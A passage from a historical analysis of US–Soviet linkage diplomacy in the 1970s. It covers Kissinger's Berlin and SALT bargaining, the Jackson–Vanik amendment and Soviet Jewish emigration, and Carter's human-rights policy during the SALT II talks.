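Kissinger had better results with Berlin. West Berlin lay inside communist East Germany, and Soviet and East German authorities had repeatedly interfered with traffic to it. In August 1970 the West German chancellor, Willy Brandt, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union renouncing the use of force and accepting Europe's existing borders. He would not seek ratification until the four powers responsible for Berlin (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union) had reached a satisfactory agreement on the city. Soviet leaders wanted the treaty, so they had a strong reason to compromise.

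Nixon wanted a SALT agreement and a summit. On 9 January 1971, Kissinger offered Dobrynin compromises on both Berlin and SALT. The SALT proposal combined a separate agreement on missile defences with a freeze on new land-based intercontinental missiles. Kissinger also said that because of the 1972 election, "all that realistically remains is just 1971." He risked weakening his bargaining position by revealing that Nixon was in a hurry.

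Dobrynin saw how he could use Nixon's priorities. In a cable of 14 February 1971, he told his government that Nixon cared most about SALT and the summit and less about Berlin. Dobrynin argued that Nixon might lose the summit if he was too obstructive over Berlin, but that being too generous would give up a "kind of guarantee" that Soviet leaders would hold it. He thus described linkage as a constraint on both governments. He had already advised Moscow to receive Edmund Muskie, a potential Democratic rival to Nixon, because such visits could put pressure on the president.

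Both sides got much of what they wanted. In May 1971 they announced that they would negotiate limits on missile defences together with some measures on offensive weapons. This pairing mattered a great deal to Nixon. Garrity and Mahan count about 100 SALT-related conversations in his secret recordings from mid-February to the end of May. In September the four powers signed the Berlin agreement. The Soviet government promised unimpeded civilian traffic to West Berlin, and the Western powers confirmed that West Berlin was not a constituent part of West Germany. The superpowers announced the summit in October.

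Soviet conduct did change on Berlin, a long-standing dispute. The exchange resembles the mutually beneficial trades that Tollison and Willett described, and Soviet leaders could deliver what they promised, which they could not do in Vietnam. But Kissinger's link between Berlin and SALT was only one reason for the deal. Brandt had also made his treaty depend on a Berlin agreement, and Soviet leaders may have valued that treaty more than SALT.

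### Haiphong and the Moscow summit

At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam launched a major offensive in the South using Soviet weapons. On 3 April Kissinger told Dobrynin that he believed Hanoi had acted without Soviet encouragement. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I* reports that he and Nixon privately decided to threaten to abort the summit if Soviet leaders did not press Hanoi to halt the offensive and negotiate seriously, but the offensive continued.

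Nixon now had to decide whether to carry out the threat. On 5 May Ambassador Dobrynin concluded that Nixon's desire for the summit was restraining him from any particularly serious military action against North Vietnam. Three days later Nixon announced that American forces were mining Haiphong harbour, the main port for North Vietnam's seaborne supplies. He left Soviet leaders to decide whether to cancel the summit. They protested but received him in Moscow two weeks later, and he and Brezhnev signed the SALT I agreements.

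Kissinger's supporters can fairly say that Soviet leaders valued détente enough to welcome a president who was attacking their ally. But Kissinger had wanted them to restrain Hanoi, and the welcome does not show that they did. They refused to let the war disrupt cooperation they wanted, which is compartmentalization. The United States also dropped its own condition. Kissinger had told Dobrynin in June 1969 that there was no prospect of a summit without a settlement in Vietnam.

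Soviet leaders had other reasons to go ahead with the summit. The West German parliament was about to vote on Brandt's treaty, and a new crisis might have helped its opponents. Cancelling it would also have left Nixon on better terms with China, which he had visited in February, than with the Soviet Union.

The Vietnam peace agreement of January 1973 is equally hard to credit to linkage, because the United States moved a long way toward Hanoi's terms before Hanoi signed. The agreement allowed North Vietnamese troops to remain in the South, a concession Kissinger had outlined to Dobrynin two years earlier. He had also told Dobrynin in May 1969 that Washington could accept any political system in South Vietnam after a "fairly reasonable interval."

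### The October 1973 war

At the 1972 summit, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a statement of principles in which each government promised not to seek unilateral advantage at the other's expense. Events in the Middle East soon tested that promise. In June 1973 Brezhnev pressed Nixon for a joint approach to an Arab–Israeli settlement and warned of war, but Nixon did not take up the proposal. On 6 October Egypt and Syria attacked Israel.

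Soviet leaders learned of the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel a few days before it began in October 1973. They flew Soviet families out of Egypt and Syria but sent Washington no explicit warning. If détente gave them a stake in restraint, they might have been expected to send one. During the war both superpowers flew weapons to their clients, but they also worked together to stop the fighting. Kissinger went to Moscow on 20 October and agreed on the text of a cease-fire resolution, which the UN Security Council adopted two days later.

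The cease-fire broke down as Israeli forces surrounded an Egyptian army. On 24 October 1973 Brezhnev proposed sending a joint Soviet–American force and said he might act alone if Nixon refused. American officials put their forces on a higher nuclear alert, and Egypt then dropped its request for superpower troops. Fear of a direct clash and Egypt's desperate military position explain this outcome better than any Soviet wish to protect SALT. Neither government threatened to end the arms talks, and Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a new treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974.

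Kissinger then used his mediation between Israel and Egypt to reduce Soviet influence in the region. In *Détente and Confrontation* (1985), the historian and former SALT official Raymond Garthoff argued that American leaders expected Soviet restraint while still seeking advantages of their own. Soviet leaders had reason to doubt that they would gain anything by holding back elsewhere.

### Angola

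Angola became independent from Portugal in November 1975, during a civil war among three movements. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola (MPLA). The United States secretly armed the MPLA's rivals, and South Africa invaded to help them. Cuba sent thousands of combat troops, and Soviet aircraft later helped transport them. By early 1976 the MPLA had largely won.

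Kissinger asked Soviet leaders to end the intervention in Angola, warning that they could not expect détente to survive it. He had little to back up the warning. The Jackson–Vanik amendment had already blocked the trade benefits he had hoped to offer. In December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off covert aid to the MPLA's opponents, and in January Ford ruled out using grain sales as leverage. The administration postponed some joint commissions, but Kissinger still went to Moscow that month to negotiate on SALT.

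Soviet conduct in Angola did not change. As with Vietnam, Washington may have overestimated how much control Soviet leaders had, because Fidel Castro appears to have decided on his own to send troops. But Soviet leaders could have withheld weapons and aircraft, and chose not to. They could see that Kissinger valued an arms treaty too much to give it up over Angola. This is the same credibility problem as in the worked example of arms limits and regional restraint.

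### How Soviet leaders understood détente

Soviet leaders did not think that backing revolutions abroad broke any bargain with Washington. At the Communist Party congress in February 1976, Brezhnev said that détente did not and could not abolish the class struggle. To him, détente meant avoiding war and accepting the Soviet Union as an equal, and it did not oblige Soviet leaders to abandon movements they supported.

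Soviet diplomats had said much the same in private. During the India–Pakistan war of December 1971, Kissinger accused the Soviet government of encouraging Indian aggression and said relations were at a critical moment. Yuli Vorontsov, standing in for Dobrynin, recorded asking what the war had to do with relations between the two countries. The summit plans survived that crisis too. Soviet leaders were willing to trade one issue for another, as they did over Berlin, but they did not accept that Washington could make arms talks conditional on their general good behaviour.

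### Linkage or China?

China gave Kissinger another source of pressure on Soviet leaders. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, and by June Dobrynin was calling China "our chief security problem." In a background briefing for Time's correspondents in December 1970, Kissinger said the United States could gain leverage over Moscow simply by letting others know it was rethinking its China policy. William Hyland, who worked for him, recalled that in January 1971 Kissinger planned to seek agreements on Berlin and SALT while signalling to China that Washington was ready for a major move.

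By improving relations with Beijing, Kissinger made it more dangerous for Soviet leaders to have no agreements with Washington, which gave them a reason to accept terms they might otherwise have refused. Unlike linkage, this pressure did not require him to demand particular Soviet conduct in return for staying away from China.

The timing suggests that the US opening to China did much to bring about the summit. In July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit China. Kissinger found Dobrynin "totally insecure" at their next meeting, and the State Department history reports that Soviet leaders suddenly showed renewed interest in a summit. But they had already accepted the outline of a SALT deal in May, and the Berlin talks were far advanced by the time of the announcement. The announcement cannot have caused this earlier progress, although fear of a Chinese–American understanding may have contributed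 to it.

Soviet records make China's effect harder to measure. After Nixon's announcement, Dobrynin advised his government to continue its existing policy and give Washington no reason to think that China could extract concessions. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger acknowledged that Dobrynin's reports from 1969 to 1971 mentioned China less often than his own and showed little of the Soviet anxiety he had described to Nixon. He suggested that Dobrynin may have reported on China separately. Kissinger may also have exaggerated the anxiety, since he had reason to show Nixon that the policy was working.

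Soviet leaders wanted to limit the arms race for their own reasons as well. The February 1969 intelligence estimate cited their slowing economy, the cost of new weapons and their improved position in the nuclear balance. They had agreed to talks with Johnson in 1968, before Kissinger introduced linkage and before they faced the threat of a US opening to China. The opening to China probably helped bring about the summit, and an exchange of concessions contributed a good deal to the Berlin agreement. Neither the summit nor the Berlin agreement is good evidence that withholding arms talks changed how Soviet leaders behaved in regional wars.

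In *Strategies of Containment* (1982), John Lewis Gaddis was more sympathetic than Garthoff to Kissinger's overall strategy, but he too doubted that Soviet leaders could control distant events as closely as linkage required. Kissinger defended his record partly by describing linkage more modestly. He told senators in 1972 that he had sought to move forward on many issues so that progress on one "would add momentum" to the others. This description fits the Berlin and SALT agreements, but it is a weaker claim than the one Nixon made in his letter of February 1969.

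Kissinger blamed Congress for the failure in Angola. In his memoirs he argued that it had taken away both the reward, by restricting trade, and the penalty, by ending aid to the MPLA's opponents. This helps explain why he had so little leverage in 1975, but not why he failed to get the Soviet help he wanted on Vietnam between 1969 and 1972, before Congress had taken either step.

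## What happened when Congress tied trade to emigration?

The trade restriction Kissinger complained about was the Jackson–Vanik amendment, part of the Trade Act of 1974. It made American trade benefits depend on whether the Soviet Union let its citizens emigrate. Most of the people affected were Jews who wanted to settle in Israel or the United States. The amendment's chief sponsors were Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State who distrusted détente, and Representative Charles Vanik of Ohio.

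### What the law withheld and demanded

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement. The Soviet Union would repay $722 million for American supplies sent during the Second World War, and Nixon would ask Congress to grant it most-favoured-nation status, which meant the normal tariff rates that applied to most countries' goods. Nixon needed Congress because a 1951 law had denied those rates to almost all communist countries.

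Under the Jackson-Vanik Amendment, a communist country that denied its citizens the right to emigrate could not get normal tariffs or US government credits and guarantees, and could not conclude a trade agreement with the United States. The same restrictions applied if it charged citizens more than a nominal sum for leaving or wanting to leave, according to a Congressional Research Service survey (Pregelj 2005, *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*).

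The president could restore the benefits by certifying that a country fully complied. If it fell short, he could waive the requirement, provided he told Congress that a waiver would substantially promote free emigration and that he had received assurances about the country's future practices. His initial waiver authority lasted 18 months. After that, he had to renew waivers every year, and Congress could block a renewal. A government could therefore earn a temporary reward for partial improvement.

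### The exit tax

On 3 August 1972, about two months after Nixon's visit to Moscow, Soviet leaders decreed that emigrants with a higher education must repay its cost. The Wende Museum's *The Education Tax and the Jackson-Vanik Amendment* reports that visa offices displayed charges of between 4,500 and 12,000 rubles for university graduates and more for people with advanced degrees. A young engineer earned 100 to 120 rubles a month.

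Jackson presented his proposal to American Jewish organisations that September. When he formally reintroduced it on 15 March 1973, about three-quarters of the Senate supported it. Five days later the Politburo discussed the tax on emigrants. Brezhnev complained that they had paid about 1.6 million rubles in two months and asked, "Why do we need this million?" He wanted officials to stop collecting the tax but leave the decree in force, with no written instructions in case someone let slip "that these are tactical steps."

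The threat of a law had thus led the Soviet government to stop collecting the tax before Congress passed anything. The concession was small, since only 912 of the 28,816 Jews who left in 1972 had paid it. Pregelj dates the end of the tax to late 1972, but the Politburo minutes show that officials were still collecting it in early 1973.

In April, Kissinger acknowledged to American Jewish leaders that the administration had "already used effectively" the pending trade legislation against the tax, according to the State Department's account of the meeting. He read them messages in which the Soviets promised that the exemption had no time limit. He wanted to return to private presidential pressure because he feared that further conditions would wreck a wider bargain that included Soviet restraint in the Middle East.

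Jackson wanted a law because the tax was only one of many obstacles to emigration, and Soviet leaders could bring it back. *Congressional Leaders Predict Passage of Jackson Amendment*, from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), a news service, reports that Vanik described a fear in Congress that Soviet leaders would relax their emigration policy, obtain normal tariffs and then tighten it again. Brezhnev's remark about tactical steps suggests that the fear was reasonable.

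### Quiet assurances and a public number

In December 1973, the House voted 319 to 80 to include credits in the restrictions. Kissinger then negotiated with both Soviet officials and the senators. Korey, who had helped Jewish organisations support the law, gives a sympathetic account of it in *Jackson-Vanik*. He writes that in the spring of 1974 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed 45,000 emigrants a year. The senators suggested 75,000, and Jackson later settled on 60,000.

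*Letters of Agreement on Trade and Emigration Amendment for Signature* (Office of Senator Henry M. Jackson, 1974) contains the bargain that Kissinger and Jackson reached on 18 October. Kissinger wrote that he had received assurances that the Soviet government would not punish applicants or obstruct them unreasonably. The tax would remain suspended, and emigration would rise to match the number of applicants. Kissinger gave no figure, but Jackson replied that he would treat 60,000 visas a year as the minimum standard and that he understood the president would do the same. In his own letter, Kissinger said only that Jackson's understandings would be "among the considerations" the president applied.

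Jackson announced the deal from the White House press podium. The White House's *Kissinger/Brezhnev Talks in Moscow* (1974) records that Brezhnev objected to both the number and the terms six days later. He called normal tariffs for only 18 months a "gift" he could not accept. He said his interior ministry counted about 14,000 people who wanted to leave and 1,815 pending applications, and asked where he was to find 60,000. The count did not reliably measure demand, because applicants risked losing their jobs. American Jewish leaders said in 1973 that 100,000 Soviet Jews had already been refused visas.

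Kissinger told Brezhnev that the announcement was "a trick of Jackson's" and that the administration did not regard 60,000 as its own figure. On 26 October Gromyko gave Kissinger a letter denying that the Soviet government had offered any assurances. Kissinger did not mention the letter when he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December. Ten days later the Senate approved the waiver provision 88 to 0.

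TASS, the Soviet news agency, published Gromyko's letter on 18 December. The State Department (1974) responded that the letter did not change the understandings with Jackson, but also said there was no agreement on numbers. Senator Russell Long, the Finance Committee's chairman, told reporters, "I don't pay any attention to what the Russians say anyway," according to JTA's *Supporters of Soviet Jewry React to Gromyko's Letter*. Congress passed the trade bill two days after the letter appeared.

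### The credit cap

Congress had meanwhile been reducing the reward in a separate bill. Senator Adlai Stevenson III proposed limiting Export-Import Bank credits to the Soviet Union to $300 million over four years. Soviet leaders had hoped for more than $1 billion over three years. *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the proposal to Stevenson's anger at Soviet conduct during the October 1973 war.

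Neither Kissinger nor Jewish organisations had noticed the cap. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, Dobrynin (1974) describes complaining to Kissinger about it over breakfast on 18 December. Kissinger telephoned his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, and shouted at him for not warning him. He then rang Ford and discussed threatening a veto, but the Senate approved the cap the next day.

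In January 1975 the Soviet government refused to trade on these terms, and the 1972 agreement never took effect. Korey blames the credit cap, because Soviet leaders published Gromyko's letter just as the Senate was about to approve the cap. The cap surely made the deal less attractive, but Brezhnev had already rejected Jackson's number and the 18-month limit in October. After the refusal, Jackson's aide suggested raising the cap to $1 billion. Kissinger doubted this would satisfy Soviet leaders while the other restrictions remained, and Dobrynin confirmed it would not.

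The two governments privately agreed to keep the dispute from affecting the rest of their relations, including arms talks. But Kissinger wanted to keep the public uncertain about this for a few weeks so that Congress would worry about the damage it had done. Dobrynin (1975), in *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*, also reports that Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised against increasing emigration for the time being. They thought an increase would encourage détente's opponents, while holding emigration down would show Congress that Soviet leaders did not accept the link. If Dobrynin's account is accurate, the administration was discouraging the change that the law was meant to produce.

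### What the emigration figures show

The figures for 1968 to 1973 come from JTA's *Soviet Aliya Figures* and count arrivals in Israel, which differ somewhat from Soviet counts of departures. Later figures mainly count departures and come from JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low* and *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 As More Go to Israel*.

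| Year | Jewish emigrants | Year | Jewish emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 224 | 1979 | 51,320 |
| 1969 | 3,011 | 1980 | under 22,000 |
| 1970 | 982 | 1981 | 9,447 |
| 1971 | 12,687 | 1982 | 2,688 |
| 1972 | about 32,000 | 1983 | about 1,200 |
| 1973 | about 34,750 | 1984 | 896 |
| 1974 | about 21,000 | 1985 | 1,140 |
| 1975 | 13,221 | 1986 | 914 |
| 1976 | about 14,000 | 1987 | 8,155 |
| 1977 | 16,736 | 1988 | 18,965 |
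| 1978 | nearly 29,000 | 1989 | 71,196 |

Three entries are estimates. The 1974 figure assumes that the 40% fall Korey reports for the first half of the year held for the whole year. The 1976 figure is what remains after subtracting the other years, including the 1974 estimate, from the 228,700 departures that JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* gives for 1968 to 1979. The 1983 figure assumes that the rate of about a hundred departures a month given in the Bukovsky Archive's *Jewish emigration* (2017) held all year.

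Emigration fell sharply in the first half of 1974, before the law passed, so its passage cannot have started the decline, although the dispute over the bill may have contributed. The law may have helped keep the number low in 1975, but so may Kissinger's advice. Emigration then nearly quadrupled by 1979 and almost stopped by 1984, all under the same law, so the law alone cannot explain these swings. At most, it offered a reward that Soviet leaders found more valuable, or more attainable, in some years than in others. The Soviet Union received no waiver even in 1979, though China got one that October.

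The state of détente could explain why emigration was high in 1972 and 1973, collapsed after the invasion of Afghanistan, and recovered in 1987. It explains the years between 1973 and the invasion less well. Emigration was low in 1975, soon after Ford and Brezhnev's successful meeting at Vladivostok, and peaked in 1979, when the superpowers were quarrelling over Africa.

Korey attributes that peak to Soviet leaders wanting the Senate to ratify SALT II while they were also discussing trade and credits. The timing fits, including the fall in 1980 after Carter shelved the treaty. But the explanation is inferred from dates, and it cannot account for the earlier rise in 1971 or the much larger one in 1989.

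Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to allow or restrict emigration. At the Politburo meeting in March 1973, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, warned that doctors and engineers were leaving. Kosygin wanted to keep people the state needed, and Brezhnev did not want to quarrel with Arab governments. Demand to emigrate also varied. Before 1979, rumours spread that offices would stop accepting applications because of the Moscow Olympics. The Los Angeles Times' *Offshoot of New Soviet Policy* linked the increase in emigration in 1987 to glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. His reforms are the most convincing explanation for the level of emigration in 1989, although better relations and the prospect of trade may have helped.

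On this evidence, Soviet leaders sometimes used emigration to win votes in Congress, as they did with the tax in 1973 and perhaps with SALT II in 1979. They did not allow free emigration until they were changing their policies at home.

### Quiet bargain or public condition?

Kissinger argued that the law destroyed a working bargain. In his memoirs, which Time excerpted, he credited quiet diplomacy with increasing Jewish emigration from 400 in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973, and with securing a Soviet promise of 45,000. He wrote that Jackson then "kept raising the ante." Kissinger also said in a speech, reported in JTA's *Kissinger*, that openly linking the issues had deprived Washington of its economic leverage and "sharply reduced Soviet emigration."

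Kissinger had described the bargain differently to Brezhnev in October 1974. He said that he had never mentioned Jewish emigration when they agreed on tariffs in 1972, and that Brezhnev had "consistently refused to give a specific figure." Kissinger was trying to placate his host, but Brezhnev was well placed to know whether these statements were true. The statements make it hard to credit quiet diplomacy with most of the increase in emigration in 1971 and 1972.

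Some private understanding about numbers probably did exist by 1973. That year, an Israeli official said Washington had passed on a Soviet promise to keep emigration at 30,000 to 40,000, according to JTA's *Israeli Leaders Believe Nixon-Brezhnev Talks Salutary for Soviet Jews*. Korey's account of Gromyko's offer of 45,000 also supports Kissinger here. It was easier for Brezhnev to permit a given level of emigration if he could deny having agreed to it.

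Jackson did not trust an arrangement that depended on Soviet goodwill and on a president who wanted a trade agreement. Many of the people he hoped to help agreed. In April 1973 more than a hundred Soviet Jewish activists urged American Jewish leaders not to waver. That September the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Congress that the right to emigrate was essential to mutual trust and that rejecting the amendment would be "a betrayal of the thousands of Jews and non-Jews who want to emigrate."

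The activists risked prison by supporting the law, and some continued to support it after emigration fell. Their support counters the charge that American politicians were sacrificing them for a principle the activists did not share, though it does not prove that the law worked. Jackson also argued that Soviet leaders had wanted subsidised credit more than ordinary trade, as reported in JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*. If he was right, Congress had found something they valued, but the Stevenson cap then made most of that credit unavailable.

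Both sides could cite the exit tax as evidence. A public threat moved Soviet leaders more than private requests had, but they could still save face by presenting the concession as an exemption under their own decree. They had no similar way to save face after Jackson's announcement in 1974.

### When a legislature does the tying

A president can quietly accept 45,000 emigrants instead of 60,000, but Jackson had announced his number to the press and could not easily retreat from it. Soviet leaders could not meet it without appearing to obey an American senator. Neither Jackson nor Kissinger could stop other members of Congress from changing the deal. After the October meeting, Kissinger reported to Ford that Brezhnev seemed to doubt whether the administration could deliver what it promised.

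Commitment by Congress also had the advantage of making the threat more believable. Soviet leaders could hope that a president would abandon a condition to get a treaty, as Nixon had over Vietnam, but they could not expect Congress to abandon a law it had passed by such large majorities. Lohmann's model of domestic and international commitments shows the same trade-off, in which a more believable threat is also harder to withdraw.

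In 1989 Jewish emigration exceeded Jackson's benchmark of 60,000, but the Soviet Union did not receive its first waiver until 29 December 1990, a year before it dissolved. Russia received its own waiver in 1992. In 1993 Russian President Boris Yeltsin announced that he and President Bill Clinton had decided to do away with the amendment, but only Congress could repeal it or remove Russia from it. In September 1994 Clinton found Russia in full compliance, which ended the annual waivers but left Russia subject to the law.

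Legislators also used the annual reviews to raise issues other than emigration. When they tried to block China's waivers after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, they cited weapons proliferation, trade deficits and exchange rates as well as human rights. A government that met the demand on emigration could therefore face others.

The law stopped applying to Russia after President Barack Obama signed a repeal on 14 December 2012, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment*. Congress had combined the repeal with a new human-rights measure, the Sergei Magnitsky Rule of Law Accountability Act.

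## Did Carter's human-rights policy damage the SALT II talks?

Jackson had made American trade depend on Soviet emigration policy. Jimmy Carter, who became president on 20 January 1977, wanted to criticise the Soviet government's treatment of dissidents without making anything depend on its response. Shindler reported in *Vance leaves empty-handed* that Carter rejected "linkage" between human rights and other issues. Carter expected to negotiate over arms at the same time. This was compartmentalization, except that Carter himself was starting the dispute he wanted to keep out of the arms talks.

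Ford and Brezhnev had already agreed on an outline for SALT II at Vladivostok in 1974. Each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, including up to 1,320 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. Soviet leaders wanted to turn those terms into a treaty before discussing reductions.

### The letter to Sakharov

The day after Carter's inauguration, Sakharov wrote to ask him to keep working for the release of political prisoners. The New York Times printed the letter, which Sakharov said he had not meant to make public. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance proposed replying through the Moscow embassy. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski warned in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that this could set "a dangerous precedent." He also saw a risk in involving Vance, who would soon be negotiating with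 Soviet leaders. But if Carter stayed silent, people might compare him with Ford, who had avoided meeting the exiled novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn. Carter replied on 5 February that human rights was "a central concern" of his administration, according to A Chronicle of Current Events' *Sakharov statements, Oct '76-Feb '77* (2024).

The KGB was already arresting members of the Moscow Helsinki Group, who monitored Soviet compliance with the human-rights promises in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. It detained Alexander Ginzburg on 3 February and the group's leader, the physicist Yuri Orlov, a week later. Carter's letter cannot have caused these arrests, because Sakharov did not receive it until 17 February. Sakharov had also described growing repression in his own letter in January. On 15 March the KGB arrested Anatoly Shcharansky, another member, who also campaigned for Jewish emigration.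 Anger at Carter may have contributed to that arrest.

Soviet leaders did not accept that Carter could keep human rights separate from arms control. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *CPSU CC Protocol #46/10, Instructions to the Soviet Ambassador in Washington* (1977), the Politburo told Dobrynin to protest American inquiries into Ginzburg's case. He was to ask Vance to imagine what would happen if Moscow linked its relations with Washington to American unemployment and racial discrimination. The Politburo saw raising human rights between governments as a kind of linkage, whether or not Carter attached a penalty.

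American officials were not greatly alarmed by the protest, but they thought Carter's personal involvement was pushing Brezhnev to take a stand himself. The *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Vance* called the protest "relatively mildly worded."

### Why the March 1977 mission failed

Brezhnev called Carter's first letter "in general constructive." Three weeks later, on 25 February, he accused Carter of corresponding with "a renegade" who had declared himself an enemy of the Soviet state (*Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, 1977). That complaint came at the end of a letter mostly about weapons, especially cruise missiles, which are pilotless and jet-powered. The United States was ahead in developing them, and Brezhnev called Carter's wish to leave them out of the treaty an "absolutely hopeless proposal."

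According to Dobrynin, Vance read the letter twice and said that Carter still took some international problems "too lightly." Vance had told the president several times how much cruise missiles mattered to Soviet leaders, but had not persuaded him. Dobrynin had some reason to describe the administration as divided, but Vance's later conduct is consistent with his account.

Vance arrived in Moscow at the end of March with two proposals. Carter preferred the one that would have cut both countries' forces well below the Vladivostok ceilings and limited the largest modern missiles to 150. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles, and the limit would have roughly halved the number it could keep. In return the United States would have given up a planned new missile, the M-X. The other proposal kept the Vladivostok ceilings but postponed any decision on cruise missiles and on the Backfire, a Soviet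 bomber that American officials feared could reach the United States.

| Limit for each country | Vladivostok, 1974 | Carter's preferred proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| Launchers for missiles with multiple warheads | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200, or 1,320 including bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
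| Land-based missiles with multiple warheads | No separate limit | 550 | 820 |

Neither proposal contained what Soviet leaders thought they had already obtained. In the Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977), Gromyko insisted that the Vladivostok terms covered cruise missiles and that Soviet concessions on counting multiple-warhead missiles depended on this. Vance replied that the 1974 memorandum mentioned only "air-to-ground" missiles, which he took to mean ballistic ones. Gromyko also asked whether the next American government would just as easily discard everything agreed so far.

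On 30 March Brezhnev rejected both proposals. Vance had expected objections to particular numbers and perhaps a counteroffer. In his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, he recalled that the "vehemence and finality" of the refusal angered him.

That vehemence is the best evidence that the human-rights campaign was to blame. On 24 March, days before Vance arrived, the Politburo approved measures against what it considered an American intelligence operation in support of dissidents, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *US special services in anti-Soviet campaign* (2017). In remarks quoted by the blogger emancipatory in *U.S. Foreign Policy*, Dobrynin later described the deep cuts and the new emphasis on human rights as parts of one unfamiliar agenda. If Soviet leaders shared that view, Carter's letter to Sakharov may have made them more likely to believe that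 his arms proposal was also propaganda.

But the arms proposals alone were enough to cause the failure. Soviet leaders would have objected to losing the Vladivostok terms even if Carter had never written to Sakharov. Carter concluded in his memoirs that Brezhnev's "primary objection" was to the arms proposals. The treaty he eventually signed was much closer to the Vladivostok terms than to his preferred plan, and it counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles under the 1,320 limit, much as Gromyko had demanded.

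The talks also recovered quickly once the terms changed. Dobrynin was back at the State Department within about a week, as NZPA-Reuter reported in *Quiet start to new arms-cuts talks*. In Geneva in May, Vance suggested a treaty lasting until 1985, a two-year interim agreement and a statement of principles for later talks. Negotiators could use the interim agreement for disputes they could not settle permanently. Soviet leaders bargained with Carter over arms while fighting him over human rights. Vance and Gromyko discussed the three-part structure on 19 May, according to the State Department's record. The Politburo's instructions to Soviet ambassadors denouncing the "phoney" Western campaign over human rights, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Soviet ambassadors on human rights* (2017), are dated the same day.

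Carter's officials had also become quieter about human rights by then, according to Time's *After Moscow's Frost, a Thaw in Geneva*, so the recovery in May does not fully separate the two causes. The summer of 1978 is a better test, because the quarrel over dissidents was much worse then than in March 1977.

### Vance, Brzezinski and the Horn of Africa

By that summer, Carter's advisers were also divided over Soviet conduct in Africa. In July 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a region of Ethiopia. The Soviet Union, which had armed Somalia, switched its support to Ethiopia and flew in weapons and Cuban troops. By March 1978 the Ethiopians and Cubans had driven the Somali army out.

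Brzezinski wanted Soviet leaders to face consequences for intervening in the Horn of Africa. At a White House meeting on 22 February 1978, summarised in the National Security Archive's *Global Competition and the Deterioration of U.S.-Soviet Relations, 1977-1980*, he argued for sending an aircraft carrier group to the region. Vance and Defense Secretary Harold Brown opposed it. Brzezinski also suggested closer relations with China as a way to "raise the cost of involvement for the Soviets and Cubans."

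Brzezinski thought Soviet leaders should be warned that their conduct would reduce Senate support for the treaty, but he did not propose stopping the SALT talks. On 2 March, Carter said publicly that Soviet actions in the Horn would make a SALT agreement harder to ratify, and that the United States was not the one creating the link. At a meeting of advisers that day, Vance argued that failing to obtain a treaty in Carter's first term would permanently mar the president's record. Brzezinski answered that a Senate rejection would do the same.

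Vance and Brzezinski disagreed partly about whether senators would connect Soviet involvement in Ethiopia with the missile treaty regardless of what officials said. If they would, warning Soviet leaders was only honest. Vance feared that officials who kept predicting the connection would help to create it, by telling senators that a vote on missiles was also a vote on Africa. The talks continued for more than a year after the Ogaden war, and Carter and Brezhnev signed a treaty, so Brzezinski overstated the war's effect when he later wrote that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden."

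The Soviet Union did not withdraw from Ethiopia, and the Cuban troops stayed, but the Ethiopian army stopped at the Somali border, as Vance had asked. According to the Cuban ambassador in Ethiopia, an American envoy had obtained a promise of neutrality from the Ethiopian leader, Mengistu Haile Mariam, and had dropped a demand for the immediate removal of Soviet and Cuban advisers. The army's halt therefore looks more like the result of an ordinary bargain over Ethiopia than of pressure through SALT.

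The public warnings strengthened the belief in Moscow that Carter was delaying the treaty on purpose. Brezhnev told the Politburo on 8 June that he was, and accused him of seeking re-election on an anti-Soviet platform (*Speech by L.I. Brezhnev to CPSU CC Politburo*, 1978). Carter had just said at the Naval Academy in Annapolis that Soviet leaders could choose confrontation or cooperation. Vance thought Carter's speech made the administration look more inconsistent than ever. Yet Brezhnev proposed no break in the arms talks, and he wanted his government's public reply to end by confirming its commitment to détente.

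### Arms talks during Shcharansky's trial

In May 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. On 22 June the Politburo discussed when to try Shcharansky, whom prosecutors had accused of spying for the United States, a charge Carter had publicly denied. According to the minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *Shcharansky's upcoming trial* (2018), Andropov proposed 10 July and said Dobrynin recommended this too. Vance and Gromyko were to meet in Geneva on 12 July. Andropov expected a sentence of about 15 years but said much would depend on how Shcharansky behaved. The members agreed to keep foreign journalists out of the trial.

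Vance went to Geneva anyway. According to Past Daily's *July 10 1978 Dissident Trial Moscow*, he told reporters that the trials had aggravated relations but that "SALT was something special" because it concerned the risk of mutual annihilation. Washington cancelled two lower-level missions to the Soviet Union to protest the trials.

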